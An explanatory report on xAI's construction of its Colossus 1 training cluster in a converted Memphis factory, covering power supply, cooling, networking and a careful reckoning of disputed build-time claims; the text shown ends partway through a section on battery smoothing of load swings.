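# How fast xAI built its Colossus AI clusters, from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

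## What it takes to bring a training cluster online

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are two clusters of AI chips that the American company xAI built in and around Memphis, Tennessee, to train its AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, Colossus 1 reached the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s on 2 September 2024. The H100 is a GPU, the type of chip that does the calculations in AI training, and analysts often measure a mix of chips in "H100-equivalents". On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced that Colossus 2 was running too, and called it the first training cluster to reach a gigawatt. A gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

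Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its main product is the Grok family of AI models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it twice that year, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company was called xAI when it started both clusters, and that remains the simplest name for it.

AI developers can rent computing from cloud companies, but SpaceX argues for owning it in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. It says a company with its own clusters trains models more cheaply, revises them faster and does not have to wait for outside suppliers. The claims about cost deserve some caution because a prospectus exists to sell shares. The filing also says that compute grows as fast as a company can find electricity and a "powered shell", meaning a building ready to use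 it. This is easier to accept because the rest of the industry says much the same.

### The steps of a build

Where a data center goes depends largely on how soon the site can get electricity. The property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* ranks this "speed to power" as the main criterion for choosing a site, ahead of community support and closeness to customers. The company then either builds on empty land (a greenfield build) or fits out an existing building (a retrofit), which skips most of the work of clearing the ground, laying foundations, and putting up a frame and roof. Both usually need permits for construction, water and air quality, and these filings are among the best public evidence of what a company plans, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

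The power can come from the public grid, from generators on the site, or from both. Connecting to the grid, called interconnection, begins with a request to the local utility. The utility then studies the new load, plans transmission upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and a substation, and obtains regulatory approvals (Lovely, 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). On-site generation avoids most of that wait, but it usually means gas turbines, which need their own air permit. Some sites start with one source and add the other later. According to Epoch AI, the plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas plant and add a grid connection as the site grew. According to SpaceX, xAI brought both Colossus sites online almost entirely on power it generated itself, with Tesla's container-sized Megapack batteries to steady the supply.

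Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat. According to Epoch AI, coolant usually runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a separate water circuit, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. The chillers and towers are large and sit in the open, so outsiders can follow a build from satellite images.

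Servers tend to arrive late in the process because they are expensive to leave idle. JLL forecasts that shell and core construction will cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, while fitting out the same megawatt with AI equipment can cost as much as $25 million. When Epoch AI has to guess which chips a site contains, it assumes that one quarter passes between their sale and their deployment.

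Technicians then cable the racks together so that the computers can work as a single training cluster. During training, each GPU works on its share of the calculation and repeatedly exchanges results with the others, so one bad cable or slow switch can hold up thousands of GPUs. Testing starts with the electrical and cooling systems, then moves to single servers, groups of racks, and finally the whole network. Some new hardware fails during this process. The first training job can start before this work is finished, on whatever part of the cluster already works.

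Much of the work can overlap. A utility can build its substation and factories can make the chips while contractors put up walls and install cooling units beside the unfinished building. The strict dependencies come near the end. Racks need a weatherproof hall, and switching them on takes both power and cooling. Engineers can test the full network only once the racks are running. Large sites reduce the wait by opening in stages, with one hall computing while the next is still under construction.

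Epoch AI assumes that a data center takes 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, enough time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, its researchers push the date back until they find evidence of both. The figure is a modeling default, and a builder in a hurry may well beat it. xAI claims that the first stage of Colossus 1 took less than that, at 122 days.

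### Three ways to count the watts

People in the industry describe the size of a data center in megawatts, but the same cluster can have several valid figures. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw at full load. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the number of GPUs by the server power per GPU, and then by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment in the building.

An H100 on its own draws up to 700 watts, but Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, because it also has to run ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

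Facility power is the maximum power the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. It is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The calculation for a cluster of 100,000 H100s is as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers alone | 100,000 × 1,275 watts | 127.5 megawatts |
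| IT power | 127.5 × 1.14 | about 145 megawatts |
| Facility power | 145 × 1.3 | about 189 megawatts |

The overhead is the least certain number here. Epoch AI now uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Those factors would put the same cluster between 174 and 203 megawatts. They describe peak capacity, and average overhead over a year is usually a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days.

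SpaceX reports its own measure, "nameplate compute draw", which is the number of GPUs installed at the end of a period multiplied by their "all-in power draw". It excludes cooling, distribution losses and the building's own needs. If "all-in" includes each GPU's share of its server's power, the example cluster's nameplate draw would be 128 to 145 megawatts, depending on how much of the networking equipment the phrase covers. The measure is therefore close to IT power in size, but it counts GPUs as soon as they are installed, whether or not they are running. A rise in nameplate draw shows that xAI installed chips, which may have started running later.

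Whether a site has reached a gigawatt can depend on whether IT power or facility power is counted. For November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of IT power, but well over a gigawatt of facility power. Outside estimates like this one are also rough. When the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI estimates power from the type, size and number of the cooling units and their fans. It expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between roughly 680 and 1,320 megawatts.

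### Where the clock starts and stops

Build times are even more ambiguous, because they depend on which start and end dates are used. Suppose a company buys an empty factory on 1 January and begins work on 1 March. The building is ready on 15 May and the first rack arrives on 1 June. The first training job starts on a few thousand GPUs on 1 July, technicians install the last GPU on 1 September, and the whole cluster runs together from 1 October. The company could truthfully announce that it went from first rack to first training job in 30 days, while a critic could count 273 days from the purchase to full operation.

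Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing or construction, which it confirms from satellite images or local permits. It then records when the site first shows signs of operation and when facility power reaches a gigawatt. This method treats every site alike, but it leaves out the months spent negotiating for land or power before work on the site begins, and the years someone else spent putting up a building that the company later converts. Cloud cover and gaps between good images also make the dates less precise.

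Companies have no common rule for when to stop counting build time. Epoch AI notes that some use the date a site first draws operating power, while others use the date its computing clusters come online. "Online" can mean that a single hall is working or that every GPU is. SpaceX gives a number of days for bringing a "first cluster" online without saying what event the count starts from or how many GPUs were working when it ended. Build times can't be compared between companies without both details.

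### How long it usually takes

SpaceX compares its own speed with an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt greenfield data center online. It calls the comparison illustrative, which is about right, because xAI started with an existing factory and timed only a first cluster, while the benchmark starts from bare ground. The difference in size, if anything, makes the comparison unfair to xAI, since 100,000 H100s need well over 100 megawatts.

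Two years is nevertheless a reasonable figure for ordinary construction. Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets. The data firm Sightline Climate puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), but warned that as many as half of the projects due in 2026 could face delays. Part of the difference between these ranges probably again comes from what is being timed, since one is for a "shell" and the other for a "build".

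More than half of the data center projects under way in 2025 had construction delays of three months or more, even though developers ordered materials up to 24 months ahead, according to JLL figures in Facilities Management Advisor. Equipment now takes 33 weeks to arrive on average, 50% longer than before 2020. Shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

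Getting a grid connection takes longer than constructing a building. The average wait exceeds four years in the main data center markets, according to JLL. Lovely gives this as a national average, but JLL's figure covers only the busiest markets. Waits have clearly grown, though. Lovely puts them at 12 to 18 months as recently as 2022, and says a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia now takes seven years. The property firm CBRE gives a somewhat lower estimate, finding that waits of two to four years are common in core US markets, as Area Development reports. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers.

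Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that US power plants completed in 2025 had taken a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. This delay affects data centers indirectly, because a utility short of generation has to wait for those plants before it can promise anyone a gigawatt. Companies typically ask to have that power within two years, according to Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of data center projects would probably miss their owners' hoped-for schedules. Some companies will accept a provisional connection, which lets the utility interrupt supply when the grid is under strain.

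A company that asks for grid power on the day it breaks ground could finish the building in two years and then wait another two for power. Lovely advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment, with a delivery date, before design work goes far. JLL expects more developers to generate power on site with gas until the grid connection is ready. To finish in much less than two years, a developer has to do that and also shorten construction, most simply by starting with an existing building.

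## Colossus 1: the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days

At the launch of the Grok 3 model in February 2025, Musk said he had been told that a data center for xAI would take 18 to 24 months to build. He said waiting that long would make losing certain. So instead of constructing a building, xAI looked for a vacant factory in good condition. It found one in Memphis that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*.

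xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* mentions only the upper figure, 24 months. Neither account identifies who made the estimate or what it covered, but it is in line with what ordinary construction takes.

### Getting the factory

The factory dates from 2013 and has 785,000 square feet of floor space. Electrolux stopped production there in 2022 and moved the work to Springfield, Tennessee. In December 2023, Electrolux sold the plant for $35 million to an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that buys and renovates industrial property, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. The deal also included 580 acres of surplus land.

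xAI rented the building from Phoenix. Ritter and Kirk (2025), writing for the property news service CoStar, say it had a lease "by March" 2024, and xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* also dates the company's arrival to that month. If so, the lease came together quickly. On Sunday 10 March Ted Townsend, who runs the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, was still pitching the city to Musk on a video call from a hotel in Austin. He felt he had "one shot", as Surrett (2024), in *Behind the Musk deal*, reports. That leaves three weeks at most between the pitch and the lease.

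Other reports give June 2024 as the starting point. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, says xAI selected the site only that month, and CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) says xAI has operated it as a data center since then. Both probably reflect the public announcement on 5 June. City councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton learned of the project from the evening news that day, according to Michigan Public (2024).

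The Greater Memphis Chamber (2024) announced only that xAI "would occupy" a former factory, because the project still needed approval from the local development board, the region's power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and other authorities. Work on the site had started at least six weeks before the announcement. xAI was evidently willing to spend money on a building before it had every approval, which saved weeks that a more cautious company would have lost.

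Musk had given investors a much slower schedule. In a May presentation, he said he wanted a 100,000-chip computer running by fall 2025, according to the Daily Sabah's summary of Gardizy's *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’*. The same report mentioned the cloud company Oracle as a possible partner. Contractors were already working in Memphis by then. Musk may have given investors a date he was sure to beat, or the plan may have covered more than the first stage. In July, Data Center Dynamics reported that he intended to add 300,000 newer GPUs the following summer and have the whole project running by fall 2025.

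SpaceX bought the building from Phoenix in May 2026 for $185 million, more than five times what Phoenix had paid. By then it was a working data center, and the property had shrunk to 217 acres.

### What the building had, and what it lacked

The factory already had the right zoning, according to xAI. It also had seven loading doors at dock height, nine doors a vehicle can drive through, and 62 truck wells, which are sunken bays that bring the bed of a trailer level with the floor. These were useful because every rack, pipe and drum of cable had to arrive by truck within a few months. *Designing xAI's First Supercomputer Facility*, by Gresham Smith, the design firm behind the conversion, describes the building as the first of several on the Memphis campus.

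The site did not have enough electricity. In July 2024 it had 8 megawatts, and its substation could handle 50 at most, according to Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on large computers. At full load, 100,000 H100s need about 189 megawatts with cooling, so 8 megawatts would have run about 4,000 of them. TVA has a 1.1-gigawatt gas plant across the street, but even a customer next door needs a substation and a supply agreement. xAI asked for 150 megawatts from the grid and brought in gas generators on trailers to cover the shortfall.

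The site also lacked cooling, so xAI had to install pipes, pumps and outdoor equipment. Hetzner reports that the city's utility estimated the cluster would need up to a million gallons of water a day.

### Racks that arrive as finished units

Most of what outsiders know about the interior comes from *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024). Patrick Kennedy, of the hardware review site ServeTheHome, visited once during construction and again when the cluster was running. The server maker Supermicro sponsored the article, Musk's team approved the visit, and Kennedy deliberately left some details vague. The article is a good source on the hardware but a weaker one on whether everything went smoothly. It covers only the Supermicro equipment, about half the racks. Dell supplied the rest, according to Lockwood.

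Colossus 1 is built from repeated groups of 512 GPUs, each of which works as a small cluster on its own. A group consists of eight racks and their networking. Each rack holds eight servers, with eight H100s per server, and its own cooling pump. The table below assumes that Dell's racks hold as many GPUs as Supermicro's.

| Unit | GPUs in each | Number needed for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 12,500 |
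| Rack | 64 | about 1,560 |
| Group of racks | 512 | about 195 |
| Data hall | 25,000 | 4 |

This speeds up construction because crews learn one installation job and repeat it about 1,560 times. Engineers can also start up and test a group of 512 GPUs while the neighboring floor is still empty. Nvidia dates the hardware's arrival to when "the first rack rolled onto the floor", which suggests that the racks reached Memphis with the servers already installed. Assembling racks in a supplier's factory moves that work off site and lets it continue while electricians and pipefitters are still working in the hall.

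There is direct evidence of such overlap in Memphis. Musk announced the first training run on 22 July, yet in August Kennedy met the people installing the network cables. He also watched crews haul large power cables into place and saw racks come online while construction continued. He attributes the speed to an influx of specialists from different companies who worked side by side and had little patience for disputes between vendors. His explanation is an impression from a sponsored visit, but it fits the dates.

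### Cooling without cooling the room

A Supermicro rack draws about 82 kilowatts at full load, based on Nvidia's rating for its own eight-GPU server. Liquid removes most of the heat. A coolant distribution unit at the bottom of each rack, made up of a heat exchanger and pumps, passes the heat to the building's water circuit.

Memory, power supplies and network cards still depend on fans, which blow warm air out of the back of the rack. Data centers usually need large air handlers to remove that heat. At Colossus, the rear door of each rack is a radiator, fed by the same water, that cools the air before it returns to the room. Kennedy describes the aim as making each rack "cooling neutral" to the room.

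This is useful when converting a factory. xAI had to run water and power to each row of racks, but it did not have to install air conditioning for well over 100 megawatts of heat in a former appliance factory. The rear doors also cool storage, ordinary processors and network switches, so liquid-cooled and air-cooled equipment can share a hall.

The servers are also easy to repair. Hoses detach by hand, and technicians can slide out a tray of components without removing the server from the rack. Each coolant unit has spare pumps and power supplies, so a pump or power supply can fail without stopping the 64 GPUs the unit cools. Some parts in 12,500 new servers will fail in the first weeks, and quick repairs shorten the time needed to get everything working at once.

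xAI began with outdoor air-cooled chillers, which use fans to release heat and need no cooling tower. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which draws on satellite images, shows that xAI was installing large cooling towers by September 2025 and had disconnected or removed the last chillers by February 2026. xAI apparently chose the equipment it could get running soonest and installed the permanent system later.

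### One network for 100,000 GPUs

Many supercomputers link their processors with InfiniBand, a specialized type of network. xAI chose Ethernet, the technology behind ordinary office networks, in a much faster form. Every GPU has its own network card with a 400-gigabit connection, 400 times the speed of a common office link. A ninth connection serves the ordinary processors in each server and runs over a separate network, which brings the total to 3.6 terabits per second for each server. (xAI itself gives 2.8 terabits, without a breakdown.)

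The GPU network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving either machine's processors. Musk's announcements refer to "a single RDMA fabric", meaning that any GPU can reach any other this way.

The switches form a tree with three layers because two layers could not connect 100,000 GPUs. According to Lockwood, xAI used Nvidia's SN5600 switch, which can serve 128 links at 400 gigabits. In a two-layer network running at full speed, each lower switch uses half its links for GPUs and half for the upper layer. At most 128 lower switches fit, so the limit is 128 × 64, or 8,192 GPUs. A third layer raises the limit to more than 500,000 but requires more switches and much more cable. The servers alone need 112,500 optical connections, not counting the links between switches, and Kennedy notes that installers cut each fiber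 to length and labeled it.

Ethernet switches normally assign each stream of data to a path without checking how busy the path is, so two heavy streams can collide on one link while another sits unused, which delays the whole training job. Nvidia says its Spectrum-X equipment kept data throughput at 95% on Colossus, with no packets lost to such collisions, but the company was advertising its own product and gave no details of the measurement. xAI did later train Grok 3 on the cluster, which would have been difficult if the network had performed badly.

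Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI did not intend the four halls of Colossus to run as a single system, but there is no firmer evidence for this. A cluster's network can connect every hall and still be slower between halls than within them, in which case engineers would tend to keep each training job inside one hall.

### Nineteen days to the first training run

On 22 July 2024, Musk posted that training had started at "~4:20am local time" on 100,000 H100s, Tom's Hardware reported. In an interview released the same day, he said that going "from getting hardware to beginning training" had taken 19 days, according to The Stack. Nvidia later gave the same number, counting from the first rack, so that rack must have arrived around 3 July.

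According to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying by October that the entire 100,000-GPU computer had been built in 19 days, a job that normally takes four years. Nvidia's press release contradicts him. It gives 122 days for building the facility and the computer, and 19 days only for the time from first rack to first training. The Stack objected that the chip company Cerebras had set up its Andromeda supercomputer faster, in three days, but Andromeda consists of 16 machines, so the comparison is not much use.

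Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated from the site's power supply how many GPUs could have been training on 22 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*. At first he thought Musk's claim was impossible, because the site was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. Then he found 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each in satellite images. Together with 8 megawatts from the grid, they gave the site 43 megawatts, which Patel judged enough for about 32,000 GPUs "if you're limiting power some".

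A supply of 43 megawatts gives 32,000 GPUs 1,344 watts each. The servers alone can draw up to 1,275 watts per GPU, which leaves almost nothing for cooling and the network. With typical overhead, 43 megawatts would run about 23,000 GPUs at full load. Patel estimated that all 100,000 would need around 155 megawatts, and the new substation that could deliver it was not due until the last quarter of the year.

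On the day Musk announced a 100,000-GPU cluster, the site had power for roughly a quarter to a third of it. That is an upper limit, because xAI may have installed fewer GPUs than the site could power. Installing 32,000 GPUs in 19 days would have required about 26 racks a day, which is fast but conceivable with crews working in parallel. Data Center Dynamics doubted that real training had begun, because debugging a new cluster takes time. The evidence for July supports, at most, a first job on part of the cluster.

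### From one hall to four

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s and 35 megawatts of IT power on 11 August, and the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts on 2 September. The August figure matches one complete hall. With cooling, 35 megawatts of computing needs about 45 megawatts, which is close to the power supply Patel had found in July.

Taken literally, the two estimates mean that xAI brought 75,000 GPUs into use in 22 days, or more than 50 racks a day. Many of those racks may already have been in the halls, waiting for power or network connections. But Epoch AI uses company statements as well as satellite images, and its September estimate is dated 2 September, the day Musk announced that the full cluster was online. That date probably comes from his post, so it can't independently confirm his claim.

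The 139-megawatt figure doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's power estimates come to about 1,400 watts per GPU on both dates, so Epoch AI probably calculated them from the number of GPUs instead of measuring power separately.

With cooling, 139 megawatts of IT power would bring the whole site to around 180 megawatts, more than the 150 xAI had requested from the grid. Kennedy helps reconcile these figures by pointing out that AI servers do not run at their full rating around the clock, and that their consumption rises and falls sharply as the GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. xAI used batteries to absorb those swings.

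Musk posted on 2 September that xAI had brought its "100k H100 training cluster online" over the weekend. Within days, The Information, a technology news site, reported that two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the facility's power capacity believed fewer than half of the GPUs were running, mainly because of limits on power or networking gear. Later that month Semafor, also citing unnamed sources, reported that all 100,000 had run simultaneously for the first time in the week of 27 September.

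These accounts are consistent. If the whole cluster first ran together in late September, it was not yet doing so on September 2, and by "online" Musk meant something less, perhaps that the last hall had power or that the network reached every rack. Anonymous sources can be wrong, and Semafor's may have wanted to answer the earlier report. But xAI has published nothing showing that 100,000 GPUs were working in early September. Kennedy later found all four halls running, so xAI did finish the cluster, and the completion date is uncertain only by a matter of weeks.

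The Information reported that employees of a competing data center company flew over the site in a propeller plane and photographed the gas turbines and what they could see of the cooling system.

### Counting the 122 days

In the September announcement, Musk claimed that the work took 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back from 2 September puts the start on 3 May. If the cluster came online on the Saturday of that weekend, the work started on 1 May.

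It is probably a coincidence that counting back 122 days from the first training run on 22 July gives 22 March, in the month when xAI says it arrived in Memphis. No source ties the 122 days to the July start, and xAI's own timeline rules out the March date. The company counts 276 days from "groundbreak" in May 2024 to the doubling of the cluster in February 2025. Counting 276 days from 3 May leads to 3 February 2025, while counting from 22 March leads to 23 December 2024.

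Counting from May slightly favors xAI. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site, which is 131 days before 2 September. Satellite images are infrequent, so work may have begun earlier. xAI could reasonably treat the road as preparation and count from when work on the building began. The nine-day difference matters less than the choice of end date or the weeks of planning before construction.

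| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April, first visible site work | 22 July, first training announced | 89 |
| 24 April, first visible site work | 11 August, about 25,000 GPUs | 109 |
| 3 May, start implied by Musk's post | 2 September, "online" | 122 |
| 24 April, first visible site work | 2 September, "online" | 131 |
| 24 April, first visible site work | week of 27 September, all GPUs running together | about 155 |
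| 10 March, Musk's call with the Chamber | 2 September, "online" | 176 |
| 10 March, Musk's call with the Chamber | week of 27 September, all GPUs running together | about 200 |

The 122 days are a fair count of the time from the start of main construction to the day xAI declared the cluster online. About 155 days is a better figure for the full build, from the start of visible work to every GPU running together. For a company planning a similar build without a site, the 200-day figure is the most relevant.

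Even 200 days is under seven months, compared with the 18 to 24 months Musk had heard. Part of the difference comes from xAI's decision to use a building that Electrolux had finished eleven years earlier. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is a better comparison because it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. Musk's call with the Chamber took place before xAI had a lease. xAI announced its first training run 134 days after that call and 89 days after the first visible work on the site.

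## Colossus 1: doubling to 200,000 GPUs

xAI says it doubled the cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. The company made the claim at the Grok 3 launch in February 2025, as Teslarati reported, and still makes it on its website.

Musk announced the expansion on 2 September 2024, in the same post that declared the first 100,000 GPUs online. He expected the doubling to take a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Ninety-two days after that post was 3 December, but Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the post. By then the cluster had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent.

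### Ninety-two days or 168

xAI's own timeline fits the later date better. Of the 276 days that xAI counts from groundbreaking to the doubled cluster, the first stage took 122, which leaves 154 for the second. The 92-day figure can be right only if the count began around early November, two months after the first stage ended. That is possible, since Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, describes the doubling as a second construction phase, but there is no direct evidence of a November start.

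| End date | Basis | Days after 2 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | 92-day claim, counted from Musk's post | 92 |
| About 3 February 2025 | xAI's 276-day timeline | 154 |
| 17 February 2025 | Epoch AI's date for 200,000 GPUs | 168 |

The expansion was unfinished on 28 October, when Musk wrote that Colossus was "soon to become" a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, as Tom's Hardware reported. Fortune (2025) still put the site at 100,000 GPUs on 7 January, though it may have been repeating an old figure.

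These dates could describe different events, the earliest being the installation of the last GPU. Another 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,560 racks, so installing them in 92 days would take 17 racks a day. In the first stage, xAI averaged about 18 a day from the arrival of the first rack in early July to late September, when the whole cluster reportedly first ran together. Crews with that experience could plausibly have installed the second 100,000 GPUs by early December.

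The doubling could instead be dated to when all of those GPUs had power, which would be later but could also have happened by December. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unofficial compilation of permit and court papers, lists 27 gas turbines on the site on 24 November, with a combined capacity of 413 megawatts. That total is probably too high, because the list for the following February adds three 16.5-megawatt turbines and several other items, yet its total is barely larger. But even if the November figure is 150 megawatts too high, the turbines and the grid together could have supplied more than 300 megawatts, which exceeds the 250 megawatts Musk gave as the site's power at the Grok 3 launch.

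The last step is running the GPUs together in one training job. On 17 February xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", according to Epoch AI. That number matches the count of H100s, so xAI may have been using the H200s for something else. xAI's website gives two sizes for its "single interconnected cluster", 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs. Connected GPUs do not all have to run the same job, and in February xAI reported only jobs using at least three quarters of the 200,000. Engineers had to fix faults along the way, including mismatched firmware, bad cables and bit errors from cosmic rays, according to Buntz.

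Grok 3's training doesn't show when xAI doubled the cluster, because xAI could have trained the model on the original 100,000 GPUs alone. According to Teslarati, the main training run ended in early January. Buntz cites a reported total of 200 million GPU-hours. The original GPUs could have supplied about 240 million GPU-hours between late September and early January.

The 92 days are therefore probably the time it took to install the hardware. Five to five and a half months is a safer estimate of how long a lab would need before it could train on a doubled cluster. That is still quick, but longer than xAI says the first stage took, even though the building, suppliers and design were already in place.

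### The last 30,000 GPUs

xAI made one more large addition to Colossus 1, of about 30,000 GB200s, a newer generation of Nvidia chip that comes in racks of 72. Epoch AI dates it to 22 July 2025. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, give the same mix that September, with roughly 200,000 older GPUs, 30,000 GB200s and a total of about 300 megawatts. Anthropic, which began renting the site in 2026, put it at more than 220,000 GPUs.

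The new GB200s made up only 13% of the GPUs but more than a quarter of the computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they raised Colossus 1 from 200,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents, and its IT power from 278 to 340 megawatts. Each GB200 added as much computing as 2.5 H100s. It also used about 40% less electricity for the same amount of computing, which made adding GB200s much better than buying more H100s at a site short of power.

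Epoch AI's estimate then dropped to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September and October 2025 and returned to 276,000 in November. The dip may reflect a temporary shortage of cooling, since xAI was replacing its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers at the time.

### How the factory got its power

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, raised the factory's grid connection from 8 to 50 megawatts by 1 August 2024, at a cost of about $760,000, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*. The existing substation could carry no more, so xAI needed a new one to get the full 150 megawatts it wanted. TVA's board also had to approve the increase, as it must for any load above 100 megawatts, the Memphis Flyer reported.

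MLGW (2024) told local groups on 1 August that it had studied the new load to make sure it could deliver 150 megawatts without harming its grid or public safety. It would need to upgrade some equipment first. It also urged TVA to make approval conditional on "demand response", an agreement under which a customer uses less power when the grid is short.

xAI wanted the power by the end of 2024, but residents' and environmental groups objected. In comments to TVA that July, the Memphis coalition (2024) argued that the load threatened the reliability of everyone else's supply, and that TVA had to carry out a federal environmental review before agreeing to serve it. The coalition also complained that MLGW had not obtained approval from its own board or the city council.

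TVA's board approved the request on 7 November. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said it could not refuse a local utility's request but could attach conditions. xAI agreed to install Megapacks and to show that it could cut its load at 30 minutes' notice.

xAI built the new substation itself, at a projected cost of about $24 million. MLGW was to take ownership, and xAI would recover the money through a monthly allowance. Epoch AI found it almost connected in a satellite image from 6 March 2025. It went into service by 1 May, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

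The grid connection was fast, taking nine months from MLGW's letter and less than six from TVA's vote. Typical waits were already 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Lovely's figures. xAI saved time by building the substation, and the TVA plant across the street probably helped. But the connection came eight months after Musk declared the first 100,000 GPUs online.

Gas turbines on trailers and skids covered the gap. At least 16 were on the site by 12 June 2024, with a capacity of 105 megawatts, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. Dylan Patel counted 14 small turbines that July, rated at 2.5 megawatts each. *xAI Colossus Memphis* also lists 14 small turbines but rates them at 5.2 megawatts each, and it adds two larger ones. If the higher figures are right and every turbine was connected, the site could have run about 60,000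 GPUs at full load when xAI announced its first training job, compared with the 23,000 to 32,000 that Patel's count implies. Even the higher estimate is short of 100,000, and some of the turbines may not have been running.

| Date | Grid supply | Gas turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| June to July 2024 | 8 MW | 16, about 105 MW |
| November 2024 | about 50 MW | 27, total capacity uncertain |
| February to March 2025 | about 50 MW | 34 or 35, about 420 MW |
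| 1 July 2025 | at least 150 MW | up to 26, about 385 MW |

The second 100,000 GPUs depended on gas even more than the first 100,000 had. In February 2025 the new substation was not yet connected, so the grid could supply only about 50 of the 250 megawatts Musk mentioned. Gas turbines must have produced the rest, about 80% of the site's electricity.

When the substation opened in May, the Chamber announced that xAI would remove the turbines serving the first stage within two months. The others, about half the total, would power the second stage until another substation was ready that fall. By 1 July, xAI had removed mostly small turbines and brought in some larger ones, so the number of turbines had fallen by about a quarter but their capacity by less than a tenth.

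The second substation was to add 150 megawatts, for a total of 300, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. It was late, or at least hard to confirm, as Epoch AI judged it complete but not connected to the building in September 2025, and there was still construction in its yard in October. Cables clearly linked it to the building by 11 February 2026.

The Chamber had said the remaining turbines would then serve only as backup. However, with typical overhead, 340 megawatts of IT power means the whole site would draw about 440 megawatts at full load. If the grid supplies 300, xAI still needs gas or batteries whenever the cluster runs near its maximum.

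### Why the load swings, and what the batteries do

A training cluster is hard for a power plant to supply because its GPUs all switch between calculating and exchanging results at the same time. Power demand falls during each exchange, when GPUs that finish early sit nearly idle until the slowest ones catch up. It also drops when the cluster pauses to save a copy of the model (a checkpoint), jumps when a job starts, and collapses when a job crashes. SemiAnalysis puts these swings at tens of megawatts within fractions of a second. Meta reported trouble with them while training Llama 3 on 24,000 H100s, less than an eighth of the number of GPUs in the doubled Colossus.

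Gas turbines cannot change their output that quickly. When the load suddenly rises, the generator slows down before the fuel supply can respond, and the frequency of the current falls. A large grid spreads the change in load across hundreds of generators, but at Colossus in early 2025, a few dozen turbines had to absorb most of it. A large enough swing could have made protective equipment shut them down.

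A Megapack can switch between charging and discharging almost instantly. Suppose a cluster draws 250 megawatts while it calculates and 200 while it exchanges results, spending equal time on each. The turbines can run at a steady 225 megawatts while the batteries supply the missing 25 during each calculation and absorb the spare 25 during each exchange. Because the cycle is short, this uses little stored energy, and the batteries mainly need enough power to cover the swing.

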